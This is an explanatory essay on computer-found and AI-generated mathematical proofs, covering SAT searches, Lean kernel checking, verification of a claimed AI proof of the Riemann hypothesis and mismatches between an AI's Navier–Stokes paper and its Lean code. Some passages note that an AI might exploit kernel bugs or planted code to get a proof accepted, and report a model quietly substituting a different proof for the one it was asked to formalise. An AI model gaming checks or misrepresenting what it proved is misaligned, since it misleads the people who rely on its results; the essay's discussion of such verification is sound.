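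Hales then organised a project called Flyspeck to formalise the proof. It finished in 2014, after taking about 20 person-years and half a million lines of code, and its members corrected hundreds of small errors. As Hales revised the text to make it precise enough for a machine, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way of dividing up space, which made the computer calculations longer but left people with only about 300 pages to read.

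One inequality in the new version is worth knowing for its own sake. In a packing of balls of radius 1, each ball near a central ball counts as 1 if it touches the central ball, 0 if their centres are 2.52 or more apart, and a proportional amount in between. The total is never more than 12. Hales and colleagues report that this inequality has also been used to solve two other open problems in geometry. Like the four-colour proof, the Kepler proof has ideas that people can learn and use, even if they leave the calculations to a machine.

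### How a search becomes a proof

The best place to start with a search is a case small enough to do by hand. The task is to colour the whole numbers from 1 upwards red or blue so that no number is the sum of two numbers of its own colour. (The two numbers may be equal.) If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. So 4 is red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 is blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. The longest possible colouring therefore stops at 4.

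Mathematicians give this problem to a computer as a logic puzzle. Each number gets a statement, "this number is red", and each sum gives two rules. For 1 + 3 = 4, at least one of 1, 3 and 4 must be red, and at least one must not be. A program called a SAT solver (short for "satisfiability") looks for a way to make each statement true or false that satisfies every rule, or shows that none exists. With more colours, each number gets one statement per colour and a rule that at least one of those statements is true.

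The largest number one can reach with a given number of colours is called a Schur number, after the mathematician Issai Schur. The Schur numbers for one to four colours are 1, 4, 13 and 44. Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, used this method to show that the number for five colours is 160. The proof takes up two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. It took more than 14 years of processor time to find and about 36 to check.

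A year earlier, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, had solved a problem for which Ronald Graham had offered $100. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem was whether all the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no triple has a single colour. This is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A computer can check a successful colouring up to 7,824 in a second, but the proof that there is none up to 7,825 takes up nearly 200 terabytes. At one character per byte and 1,000 characters a minute, reading it would take about 1.7 million working years, counted as in the reading table above.

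The bigger obstacle for a reader is that the text has no plan. The program picked a number, tried both colours, picked another, and so on, until it had split the problem into a million cases. At each stage it used a formula to choose a number whose colour would greatly simplify the remaining rules. The researchers had adjusted the formula's constants, such as 8, 550 and 25, by hand until the program ran faster. The new formula reduced the estimated running time from 300,000 processor hours to 35,000. With different constants, the program would have split the problem into a different million cases and still proved the same theorem.

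The main idea in the proof that n² + 3n is always even is to split the numbers into even and odd. The case splits in the search don't reflect an idea like this, and someone who learned one case would know little about the next. The paper itself describes such output as "a giant heap of random information".

They did extract one small explanation. If the colour of one number is fixed, to rule out swapping red and blue throughout, then about 2,304 other numbers have the same colour in every successful colouring up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 always have one colour, while 625 and 7,800 have the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², so either colour for 7,825 would complete a single-coloured triple. This argument is easy to follow, but it relies on the computer search to show that those four numbers must have those colours.

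The Schur search produced a pattern as well as a number. With two colours, the longest colouring is red, blue, blue, red, which reads the same backwards. For every number of colours up to five, at least one of the longest colourings has this symmetry, apart from a minor exception that the definition allows. Heule asks whether this holds for any number of colours, and remarks that we can probably find out only if the answer is no. People can study the pattern, but the two-petabyte proof doesn't explain it.

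### A short proof that people reworked

In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three rules are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Here x + y means "x or y" and n(x) means "not x". Under the first two rules, the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third rule is n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

The problem remained open for about sixty years. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, explain how people and a computer shared the work of solving it. Steve Winker proved by ordinary means that it was enough to find two expressions, a and b, such that a + b = a. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found them: a = x + x and b = n(n(x + x + x) + x).

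The answer makes sense in hindsight. In ordinary logic x + x + x is x, so b means "not (not x or x)", which is always false, and joining a false statement to another with "or" does not change the other's truth value. The program could not use this argument because it relies on the laws the program was trying to prove. Instead, after weeks of failed runs with other settings, it tried to rewrite expressions more than 2.6 million times over eight days.

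The proof is only 13 lines long by Dean and Naibo's count. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) gives its length as 17 steps, later reduced to eight. Such proofs contain steps like these. Line 1 is Robbins's third rule, and the other lines follow from it.

```
1.  n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x
2.  n(x + n(x + n(y) + n(x + y))) = n(x + y)
3.  n(x + n(x + y + n(x + n(y)))) = n(x + n(y))
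4.  n(n(x + x + y + n(x + n(y))) + n(x + n(y))) = x
```

A patient reader can check these lines, but it's hard to see where line 2 comes from, or that line 3 is really the same step. It becomes easier if we give two of the pieces names. Let A be x + y and let B be x + n(y). Line 1 now reads n(n(A) + n(B)) = x. Apply Robbins's rule again, with n(A) in place of x and B in place of y:

```
n(n(n(A) + B) + n(n(A) + n(B))) = n(A)
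```

By line 1, the part n(n(A) + n(B)) is x. Replacing it with x gives line 2, and the same argument with A and B swapped gives line 3. Line 4 uses the rule again, together with line 3. The good names and the reusable step make the proof something a person could reproduce the next day.

In 1998, Bernd Dahn published a version of the whole proof rewritten for human readers. *Studying Algebraic Structures using Prover9 and Mace4* (2019) also lists an unpublished version by Stanley Burris, which he called "anthropomorphized". So people did learn this machine proof. It helped that the proof was short enough to rewrite by hand and that Winker had already supplied the plan.

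McCune's work on groups is a less encouraging example. In the early 1990s he used OTTER, a related program, to look for single equations that could replace all the usual laws of a group. For groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, one such equation is ((x·y)·z)·(x·z)⁻¹ = y, where (x·z)⁻¹ is the element that undoes x·z. These groups clearly obey the equation, since x and z cancel. More surprisingly, every law of such groups follows from it, including the law that order doesn't matter. One can learn this fact in a minute, but the derivation is a chain of substitutions, and most people would have little use for it once they know that it exists.

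People who work with these programs are more enthusiastic. *A Spectrum of Applications of Automated Reasoning* maintains that axiomatic proofs of this kind are more instructive than others and more likely to provide new insights. Loop theory, which studies structures like groups except that the bracketing of a product can matter, offers some evidence for this. In *Ken Kunen*, Kinyon (2011) writes that Kunen's work, which used OTTER heavily, revolutionised the field. Kinyon collaborated with Kunen and says his view is personal. Still, loop theory suggests that specialists can get a lot from opaque deductions when they keep asking the program new questions.

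### When people found another proof

The Erdős discrepancy problem is about endless lists of +1s and −1s. Given such a list, you can pick a step size, such as 3, and add up the terms at positions 3, 6, 9 and so on, stopping wherever you like. In the 1930s Paul Erdős conjectured that for every list and every bound, some step size and stopping point give a total further from zero than the bound.

If the bound is 1, a short argument shows that no list of 12 terms can stay within it. The total after an even number of terms is even, so it must be 0. For any step size, the first two terms added are therefore opposite, as are the third and fourth, and so on. This means the 6th term on the list is opposite to the 5th (step 1), the 5th to the 10th (step 5), the 10th to the 9th (step 1), the 9th to the 12th (step 3), and the 12th to the 6th (step 6). These five reversals lead from the 6th term back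 to itself, and because five is odd, the 6th term would have to be its own opposite, which is impossible.

Nobody knows an argument like this for a bound of 2. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a SAT solver to show that a list can stay within the bound for 1,160 terms but not for 1,161. Their proof filled 13 gigabytes, and they later reduced it to 850 megabytes. Nothing in it suggested how to deal with a bound of 3.

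In September 2015 Terence Tao proved the conjecture for every bound, in about 30 pages. The online collaboration Polymath had already shown, roughly speaking, that it was enough to consider multiplicative lists, in which the 15th term, for example, is the 3rd times the 5th. Changing the step size in such a list only multiplies the totals by a fixed factor, so only step 1 needs checking. Tao showed that if the list is irregular enough, its totals grow much as they would in coin tossing. If it isn't, it closely resembles one of a few known patterns, and a separate argument shows that its totals still grow.

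The 13-gigabyte proof shows only that a bound of 2 fails at exactly 1,161 terms. Tao's proof settles the general conjecture but doesn't give that number, so it isn't a shorter version of the machine proof. Computers had also helped by producing long lists in earlier searches, which the Polymath participants studied and noticed were nearly multiplicative. Nobody has learned from the machine proof in the way the participants could learn from those examples.

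Something similar happened with the Pythagorean triples problem. Heule and colleagues had asked whether their theorem has a proof that people can read, or whether a gigantic case analysis is the best there is. Ten years later, *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples* (2026) gave a much shorter proof that every red-and-blue colouring of the whole numbers contains a Pythagorean triple of one colour. This time the proof came from ChatGPT Astra, an AI model made by OpenAI. The proof writes the two colours as 1 and −1. If a triple is not all one colour, the products of its three pairs of colour values add up to −1. The proof then studies what follows if this equation holds for every triple.

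Mathematicians had developed the tools for the new proof while working on related problems. *Partition regularity of Pythagorean pairs* (2023), for example, shows that with any finite number of colours, some Pythagorean triple has two members of the same colour. A specialist who knows that work already has much of the background for the new proof. For ten years, the theorem's only known proof was unreadable. People can now study the new one, but it's too early to say how many have learned it. The problem is still open for three or more colours, as *Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers* (2026) notes.

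### Are these proofs experiments?

Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour proof had changed what counts as mathematical knowledge. Traditionally, a proof convinces people because they can survey it, but nobody can survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof. We believe that part because we think the program was right and the machine worked, and our reasons for thinking so are much like our reasons for trusting an experiment. He concluded that if mathematicians accept the theorem, they must accept that some mathematics is partly empirical.

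Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Simon, a brilliant Martian mathematician. Simon proves many theorems in ways that others can follow. Then he begins to announce results whose proofs are too long for anyone else, and people come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer was similar, except that we have better evidence about how computers work.

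*The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* lays out the four-colour argument in a way that fits this view. It qualifies the conclusion with "almost certainly", and an error in the human reasoning or a fault in all the computers that ran the program could overturn that conclusion. Running a program on several machines makes a shared fault less likely, just as repeating an experiment does.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how we check one. We need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but a correct proof is still a proof even if nobody can survey it. On this view, computers have given mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing what a proof is. Tyler Burge also objected in 1998, but on different grounds. He argued that we may rely on a computer as we routinely rely on memory and on what others tell us, which doesn't turn our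 mathematical knowledge into knowledge about brains or voices. We need our eyes to read the screen, but what we see there need not be part of our justification for the theorem.

The cases since 1979 support part of Tymoczko's argument, but they show that the problem he noticed comes from length, not from computers as such. A machine found the Robbins proof, but a patient reader can survey it, so his argument doesn't apply. It does apply to the classification of finite simple groups, where people did the work and had to trust one another for most of it, even for the quasithin case, which was missing. If trusting a program makes mathematics partly empirical, trusting a colleague's unread manuscript should too. Burge could accept that comparison and conclude that neither kind of trust makes mathematics partly empirical.

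Teller's distinction works well for the giant searches. Simon asks people to take his word, whereas Heule and colleagues produced a record that other programs can check. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), by a different group, reconstructed the Pythagorean triples proof and rechecked it with a formally verified program. The result still depends on the translation into logic being right, but the program that did the original translation is only 19 lines long, so a person can read it. Mathematicians can therefore understand exactly what the search had to establish, and have good reason to think it did so, without being able to survey the search.

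A theorem can also stop depending on a proof that is too long for humans to check. Since 2026, mathematicians have not needed the 200-terabyte computer proof to know that every colouring of the whole numbers with two colours contains a Pythagorean triple of one colour. They still need it to know that such a triple first becomes unavoidable when the numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured.

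## How can a proof that nobody has read be checked?

Checking the record of a giant search by program is simple, because every step follows one of a few rules about "true" and "false". The Riemann proof draws on a large part of modern number theory, yet Lean checks it just as mechanically. It turns the question of whether a proof is valid into a question about types, which computers have checked for programmers for decades.

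### Theorems as types, proofs as terms

In many programming languages, every expression has a type. The type of 7 is "whole number" and the type of "seven" is "text". If a programmer gives "seven" to a function that doubles whole numbers, a type checker can find the mistake before anyone runs the program.

Lean treats mathematical statements as types too. An expression in Lean is called a term, and a term whose type is a statement is a proof of that statement. Checking a proof therefore means working out the term's type and comparing it with the theorem.

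The logical words in a statement determine what its proof looks like. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that every number has a given property is a function that takes a number and returns a proof that this number has it. A proof that at least one number has the property is a pair containing a number and a proof that this number has it.

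Here is a three-line proof that adding a whole number to itself always gives an even number.

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) :
    ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and lets n be any natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The second line states that there is a k such that n + n = 2k. The third line is the proof, which is a pair. The first half is the number to use for k, which is n itself. The second half is a proof that n + n = 2n. It uses a lemma from Lean's library, `Nat.two_mul`, which states that 2n = n + n, and `.symm` (for "symmetry") swaps the two sides of that equation.

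The kernel works through the third line from the inside out. It looks up `Nat.two_mul`, a function that takes any number and returns a proof that doubling it is the same as adding it to itself. Given n, the function returns a proof of 2n = n + n, and reversing this gives a proof of n + n = 2n. The kernel then works out what the pair needs by replacing k in the statement with the chosen number, n. This also gives n + n = 2n, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the pair had begun with n + 1, it would have needed a proof of n + n = 2(n + 1), and Lean would have rejected the proof because the two equations didn't match.

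The kernel doesn't need to understand what an even number is. It compares expressions, and calculates when two expressions look different but might have the same value, such as 2 + 2 and 4. It checks each lemma only once, so checking a very long proof takes a very large number of small checks. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the Riemann proof.

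### What is left to trust

People rarely write terms by hand. They write short commands, which a part of Lean called the elaborator expands into terms. For example, the algebra in the odd-number proof takes one word in Lean, `ring`, and the elaborator fills in the ten or so lines of rearrangement. The elaborator is large and people keep adding to it, so it probably contains mistakes, but this doesn't matter much because the kernel checks whatever term it produces. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business.

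The same goes for a proof written by an AI. People have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement, but they don't have to trust the AI or know how it found the proof.

Lean has three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets you pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third applies when you sort things into groups, such as odd and even numbers, and treat each group as a single object. It makes members of the same group stand for the same object. Mathematicians use all three without comment. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, which exposes the simplest ways to cheat. A programmer can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and the file will still compile, but `sorry` will appear in the list. Any axiom that someone has added to make a hard step easy will appear there too.

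The statement needs more care, because it includes every definition it depends on. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe a trap that works roughly like this. The example defines m as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. A human reader would stop there, because every n is n + 0 and so no such number exists. But in Lean, the function that finds the smallest member of a collection returns 0 when the collection is empty, so Lean accepts the definition, sets m to 0, and then accepts theorems about m.

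Mistakes in statements also happen on a large scale. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users soon found serious errors. According to Bastounis and colleagues, one of these users, Jack McCarthy, examined a book in which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and concluded that none of the formalised statements was accurate. Every proof in such a library can be valid even if the statements it proves are not the ones in the book.

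### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge released his proof, Kevin Buzzard posted four questions that people should ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the statement it is supposed to prove, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

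The Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop the software and its library, answered all four for the Riemann proof on 21 November. In a joint statement, which Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes at length, they certified that "both the statement and the proof" are correct.

The formal statement was the easiest part to settle, because Alpöge had not written it. He used a one-line definition that was already in Mathlib and that Loeffler and Stoll had described more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The zeta function has no proper value at 1, but Lean has to give it one, so the definition excludes that point to keep an arbitrary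 value from affecting the result. Members of the community read the definitions by hand and confirmed that they give the classical hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had also used the same functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a famous result about prime numbers, which would have been hard to do with a badly wrong definition.

Compiling the code's 175,187 files mainly took computer time, and dozens of people did it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks. He or other volunteers also compiled everything on a system cut off from the network and got a proof identical to the first one.

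Code can compile without proving what its author claims. For example, a file could define "RiemannHypothesis" to mean 1 = 1 and then prove that. To rule this out, the communities used Comparator, a program that Lean's developers launched in June 2026. It takes a trusted copy of the statement and checks that the code proves exactly that statement, with none of the underlying definitions changed. A second tool, con-leche, made the same comparison independently. Both found that the proved theorem was Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis, and the proof used only the three standard axioms.

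The kernel could still have a bug. Lean's kernel has had bugs before, and an AI that tries thousands of times to get a proof accepted might hit one that no person would. The communities therefore ran several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since two of them are unlikely to share a bug. One of these, nanoda, took 28 minutes with 80 processes running at once. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

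The comparison was still running on 20 November, but the communities certified the result a day later, so any report that nobody outside Anthropic had checked the statement is out of date. The accounts disagree on a smaller point, which is whether Lean's official kernel had accepted the full exported proof. The joint statement lists it among the programs that had. According to Maier, it had accepted all the files separately but was still working through the full export on the morning of 22 November. The communities may have been describing a different run. Either way, four independently written kernels had accepted the full export by then, and no check had rejected it.

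A proof can be certified without being officially recognized. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute wrote these rules for proofs that people read, for which a wait makes sense.

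A proof of that older kind appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft. Torres notes that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that readers, helped by AI models, had found problems in it. Those problems may or may not be fatal. But months of expert reading hadn't settled whether the 940 pages were correct, while about a day of computing settled it for 17 million lines.

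Few other machine proofs have had this much attention. When Buzzard posted his questions, nobody had run the tests for redefinitions and kernel bugs on many of the results OpenAI published in October.

### When the paper and the code differ

Most machine proofs come with both a paper and Lean code, and people who want to learn the proof will read the paper. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI said that formalising the proof and verifying the formalisation took 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said the code had also passed checks by programs that community members had written themselves.

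Bastounis, Circelli and Anders Hansen asked whether the code contains the same proof as the paper. They began with a much smaller example, the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0, p(x) is 1 but the product is −1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write this argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The Lean code compiled even though the argument they had asked the model to translate was wrong.

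The AI revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean only tests whether the code proves the theorem. If a step in the paper is wrong, or just awkward to formalise, the AI can pass by replacing it with a different step.

For the Navier–Stokes proof, the researchers took particular estimates from the paper and looked for the closest match in the code. They also asked Astra to look for discrepancies, and traced the arguments in both the paper and the code by hand. One estimate concerns an equation that can be solved by breaking a function F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Solving the equation can make wave k larger by a factor of about |k|, the size of the pair. The estimate has to control m derivatives of the solution, which can add another factor of |k|ᵐ. Controlling m + 4 derivatives of F makes its waves shrink like 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so after both factors are included,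 the waves still shrink like 1/|k|³. The number of pairs of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³, or 1/r², which is finite.

The paper's bound therefore needs four more derivatives of F than it controls in the answer. The Lean version needs five more, because it uses a sum with 1/|k|⁴ instead. The extra derivative makes the Lean bound weaker, so Lean has not certified the bound in the paper. This mismatch looks harmless, because the paper's sum is also finite and the functions involved have derivatives of every order, so a fifth is always available.

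The other main example is more awkward for a reader, because the paper and the Lean code bound the effect of pressure in a fluid differently. The paper relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean code splits the expression differently and uses an easier fact about the same operation, and its bound includes an extra quantity for how sharply the velocity varies. Neither bound simply replaces the other. A reader who gets stuck on the paper's version can't use the Lean code to check that step, because the code doesn't contain it.

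A machine check reassures a stuck reader only if the machine checked the proof they are reading. In parts of the Navier–Stokes paper, readers have no more reassurance than readers of Mochizuki, except that they know the theorem is true.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is quite possible and would explain the mismatch, but it leaves the proof in the paper without a certificate. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and the study does not claim that the paper is wrong.

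Bastounis and colleagues also conclude, more sweepingly, that translating mathematics faithfully is harder than any problem a computer can solve. They argue that a translator must know whether the objects in a text exist, as with m above, and that no program can decide this in every case. But working for every conceivable text is a demanding standard, and no human referee meets it either. Despite two mismatches in a paper of well over a hundred pages, the code may also follow the paper closely elsewhere. If it does, the code is fair evidence that the paper's plan works, though not that each line is right.

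The Riemann proof avoided this problem at first because it had no paper. People have since produced full-length prose versions, largely with AI, and these have the reverse problem. Someone has to check that the prose follows the code, and Lean can't do that.

### Yang–Mills and the right statement

The main dispute over another of OpenAI's results, on Yang–Mills theory, is about the formal statement. The theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists use it with great success, but mathematicians want a proof that its equations define a consistent theory. The Clay Institute offers a prize for proving this and also that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

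On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence. The company had finished formalising the 1,147-page proof ten days earlier. It gave the proof and the code to five physicists led by David Gross, but published neither. The physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Peter Woit of Columbia University, a critic of the project, notes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that OpenAI's own group of mathematical advisers called for immediate release.

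On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean, having checked that the formal statement matched the problem. They held back the manuscript, which they did not "claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. After more complaints, they released it about a month after the announcement. Anyone can now read its 1,147 pages and the group's assessments, which Woit describes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* as mainly checks that the Lean code matches the prose claims. The assessments of some related results are still incomplete.

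In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit objects that the proof establishes the wrong kind of existence, though he doesn't dispute its logic. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes certain properties of the result. Roughly, a proof of weak existence shows that some of the approximations to a theory settle down to a limit, but not what the limit is like. As a simple analogy, in the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, you can pick out terms that settle down to 1 or terms that settle down to −1, so knowing that some limit exists tells you little about it.

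Witten, however, called the proof a "very important milestone", and Jaffe was one of the five physicists who approved it. Witten and Jaffe wrote the problem, so their approval carries weight, but it doesn't answer Woit's narrower point about what the prize rules exclude. No kernel can settle this argument over what the statement should be. The Riemann hypothesis could be stated in one line that everybody already accepted, but a statement about quantum fields depends on many definitions, and physicists and mathematicians still disagree about which ones to use.

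### Being convinced without learning anything

With Lean, a person can become certain of a theorem without learning its proof, although the whole proof is available to read. In 1992, several computer scientists went further with the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem. They proved that a computer can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen places in it.

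Checking a few random lines wouldn't work with an ordinary proof. If one line out of 17 million is wrong, someone who reads 100 random lines has a 1 in 170,000 chance of finding it. The proof first has to be rewritten so that one mistake spoils a large part of the text. For example, you could record the numbers 3 and 5 by listing the values of 3 + 5x for every whole number x from 0 to 100. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so changing either number changes at least 100 of the 101 values. Anyone who compares the original and altered lists at a single random place will almost certainly notice the change.

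The real constructions are much more elaborate, since the checker also has to make sure that the text has the right form. Each test reads a fixed number of symbols, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes. If the theorem has no proof of the given length, any text fails at least half the time, so the chance that it passes 20 tests is less than one in a million. The checker sees only a few scattered symbols, from which nobody could learn anything about why the theorem is true.

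Zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, guarantee that the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. Suppose Ana knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbours match, and wants to convince Ben of this without showing him how. The map has four countries, A, B, C and D. Every pair except A and D shares a border, so there are five borders.

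Before each round, Ana secretly swaps the three colours around at random. She writes the new colour of each country on a card and lays the cards face down. Ben chooses a border and turns over the two cards beside it. If the colours differ, Ana collects the cards and they play again. Three rounds might go like this:

```
                  A       B       C       D       Ben turns over
Ana's colouring   red     blue    green   red
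Round 1           green   red     blue    green   B and D
Round 2           blue    green   red     blue    A and C
Round 3           red     green   blue    red     A and B
```

If Ana were bluffing, at least one of the five borders would have the same colour on both sides. Ben would have at least a 1 in 5 chance of choosing such a border, so Ana would have at most a 4 in 5 chance of getting through a round without being caught. Her chance of getting through 62 rounds would be below one in a million.

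In each round, Ben sees only two different colours, and every pair is equally likely. He could have produced the same thing by picking two different colours at random, so he learns nothing about Ana's colouring from them. Combining the rounds doesn't help him either, because red in one round has nothing to do with red in the next. He could work out a colouring himself for four countries, but he might not be able to for thousands.

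In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that a similar game, with encryption in place of the cards, can be used for mathematical proofs in general. A computer can translate the claim "this theorem has a formal proof of at most so many lines" into an enormous colouring puzzle that has a solution exactly when such a proof exists. So, as long as nobody can break the encryption, Alpöge could in principle have convinced everyone that he had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without revealing any of it.

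He published all of it instead, and a complete formal proof can at least help a reader navigate the argument. Johan Commelin and his team verified and simplified Peter Scholze's difficult argument without fully understanding it, according to slides from Lean (2026). Scholze described the software as an assistant for getting through "the thick jungle that this proof is". In the Riemann proof, a reader can pick any of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas and trace exactly what it depends on. But the 17 million lines contain no comments, so the reader has to work out what each lemma is for.

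## What have mathematicians learned from the machine proof about Navier–Stokes?

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow is so far a better test than the Riemann proof of whether experts can learn a machine proof. Specialists have had it since 8 September 2026, more than two months longer than they have had the Riemann proof, and it came with a paper as well as Lean code. At first they said it taught them almost nothing. By November, two of them had rewritten it for other readers.

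### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to every small parcel of a fluid. If u is the fluid's velocity and p its pressure, the main equation is:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu = f
```

The first term is the rate at which the velocity at a fixed point changes. The second arises because a parcel of fluid moves to places where the flow is different. It multiplies the velocity by the rate at which velocity changes from place to place, and this product causes most of the difficulty. The third term comes from differences in pressure, and the fourth from viscosity, the friction inside a fluid that evens out its speed. The f on the right is any outside force, such as stirring. A further equation expresses the assumption that the fluid can't be compressed.

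The open question was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. Real water can't do this, so a blow-up would show that the equations sometimes stop describing the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the Clay Institute's official statement offers four routes to the prize. Two require a proof that smooth flows last forever, and two require a proof that a flow can break down, with an outside force allowed.

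OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of both breakdown statements. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force that acts in a limited region for a limited time drives it to infinite speed. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, sending each other 2.7 million messages. The paper is 166 pages long, and the Lean code is about 616,000 lines, according to Gamburd. That is about 3,700 lines per page, compared with 100,000 per page for Fermat's Last Theorem, presumably because this paper includes more of its own calculations and relies less on published theory.

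Scientific American reported that many experts imagine the problem without the outside force, and that some of them might call the result a loophole. The theorem is still hard because the force has to be smooth. Any flow satisfies the equation if you define f as whatever the left side adds up to, just as you can choose any motion for a ball and work out the push that would produce it. But a ball can reach infinite speed in a finite time only if the push becomes infinite too. In a fluid, the terms on the left can all become infinite and still cancel. OpenAI's agents had to find a blow-up in which these terms cancel so well that their sum, and all its rates of change, stay finite.

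### The first readings

Two weeks after the release, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported mathematicians' reactions to the paper. James Maynard of Oxford, one of 25 Fields medallists who had signed a statement about the AI companies' goals, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper". Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, did not doubt the result, because the Lean code had compiled. But he complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, or how an idea in one place feeds into another. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

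OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* opens with about four pages on the physics, with diagrams, followed by an outline of about 18 pages. In the 140 or so pages after that, readers have to work out for themselves which estimates are essential to the proof. Tao worries that machine-written prose lacks the signs human authors use to show readers where to slow down, and that worry fits this paper well. Buckmaster found the paper badly written even though he had helped to bring one of its main techniques to the Navier–Stokes equations.

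Haste probably made it worse. OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody else had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. The agents finished on 5 September, and the paper came out three days later. Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, released his own drafts the night before OpenAI's announcement. He told NPR that they were "rushed out" too.

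Early readers also misjudged where the idea came from. In its first report, Scientific American credited the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years building blow-ups by hand. The outside force plays a similar role in their work, but the mechanism that makes OpenAI's proof succeed is different, and people needed some weeks to describe it clearly.

### A shrinking vortex

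The blow-up happens in a vortex. Near its axis, fluid spirals inwards and then escapes upwards and downwards. The fluid spins faster as it moves inwards, like a skater pulling in her arms, while viscosity carries some of the spin away. The vortex keeps roughly the same shape as it shrinks to a point.

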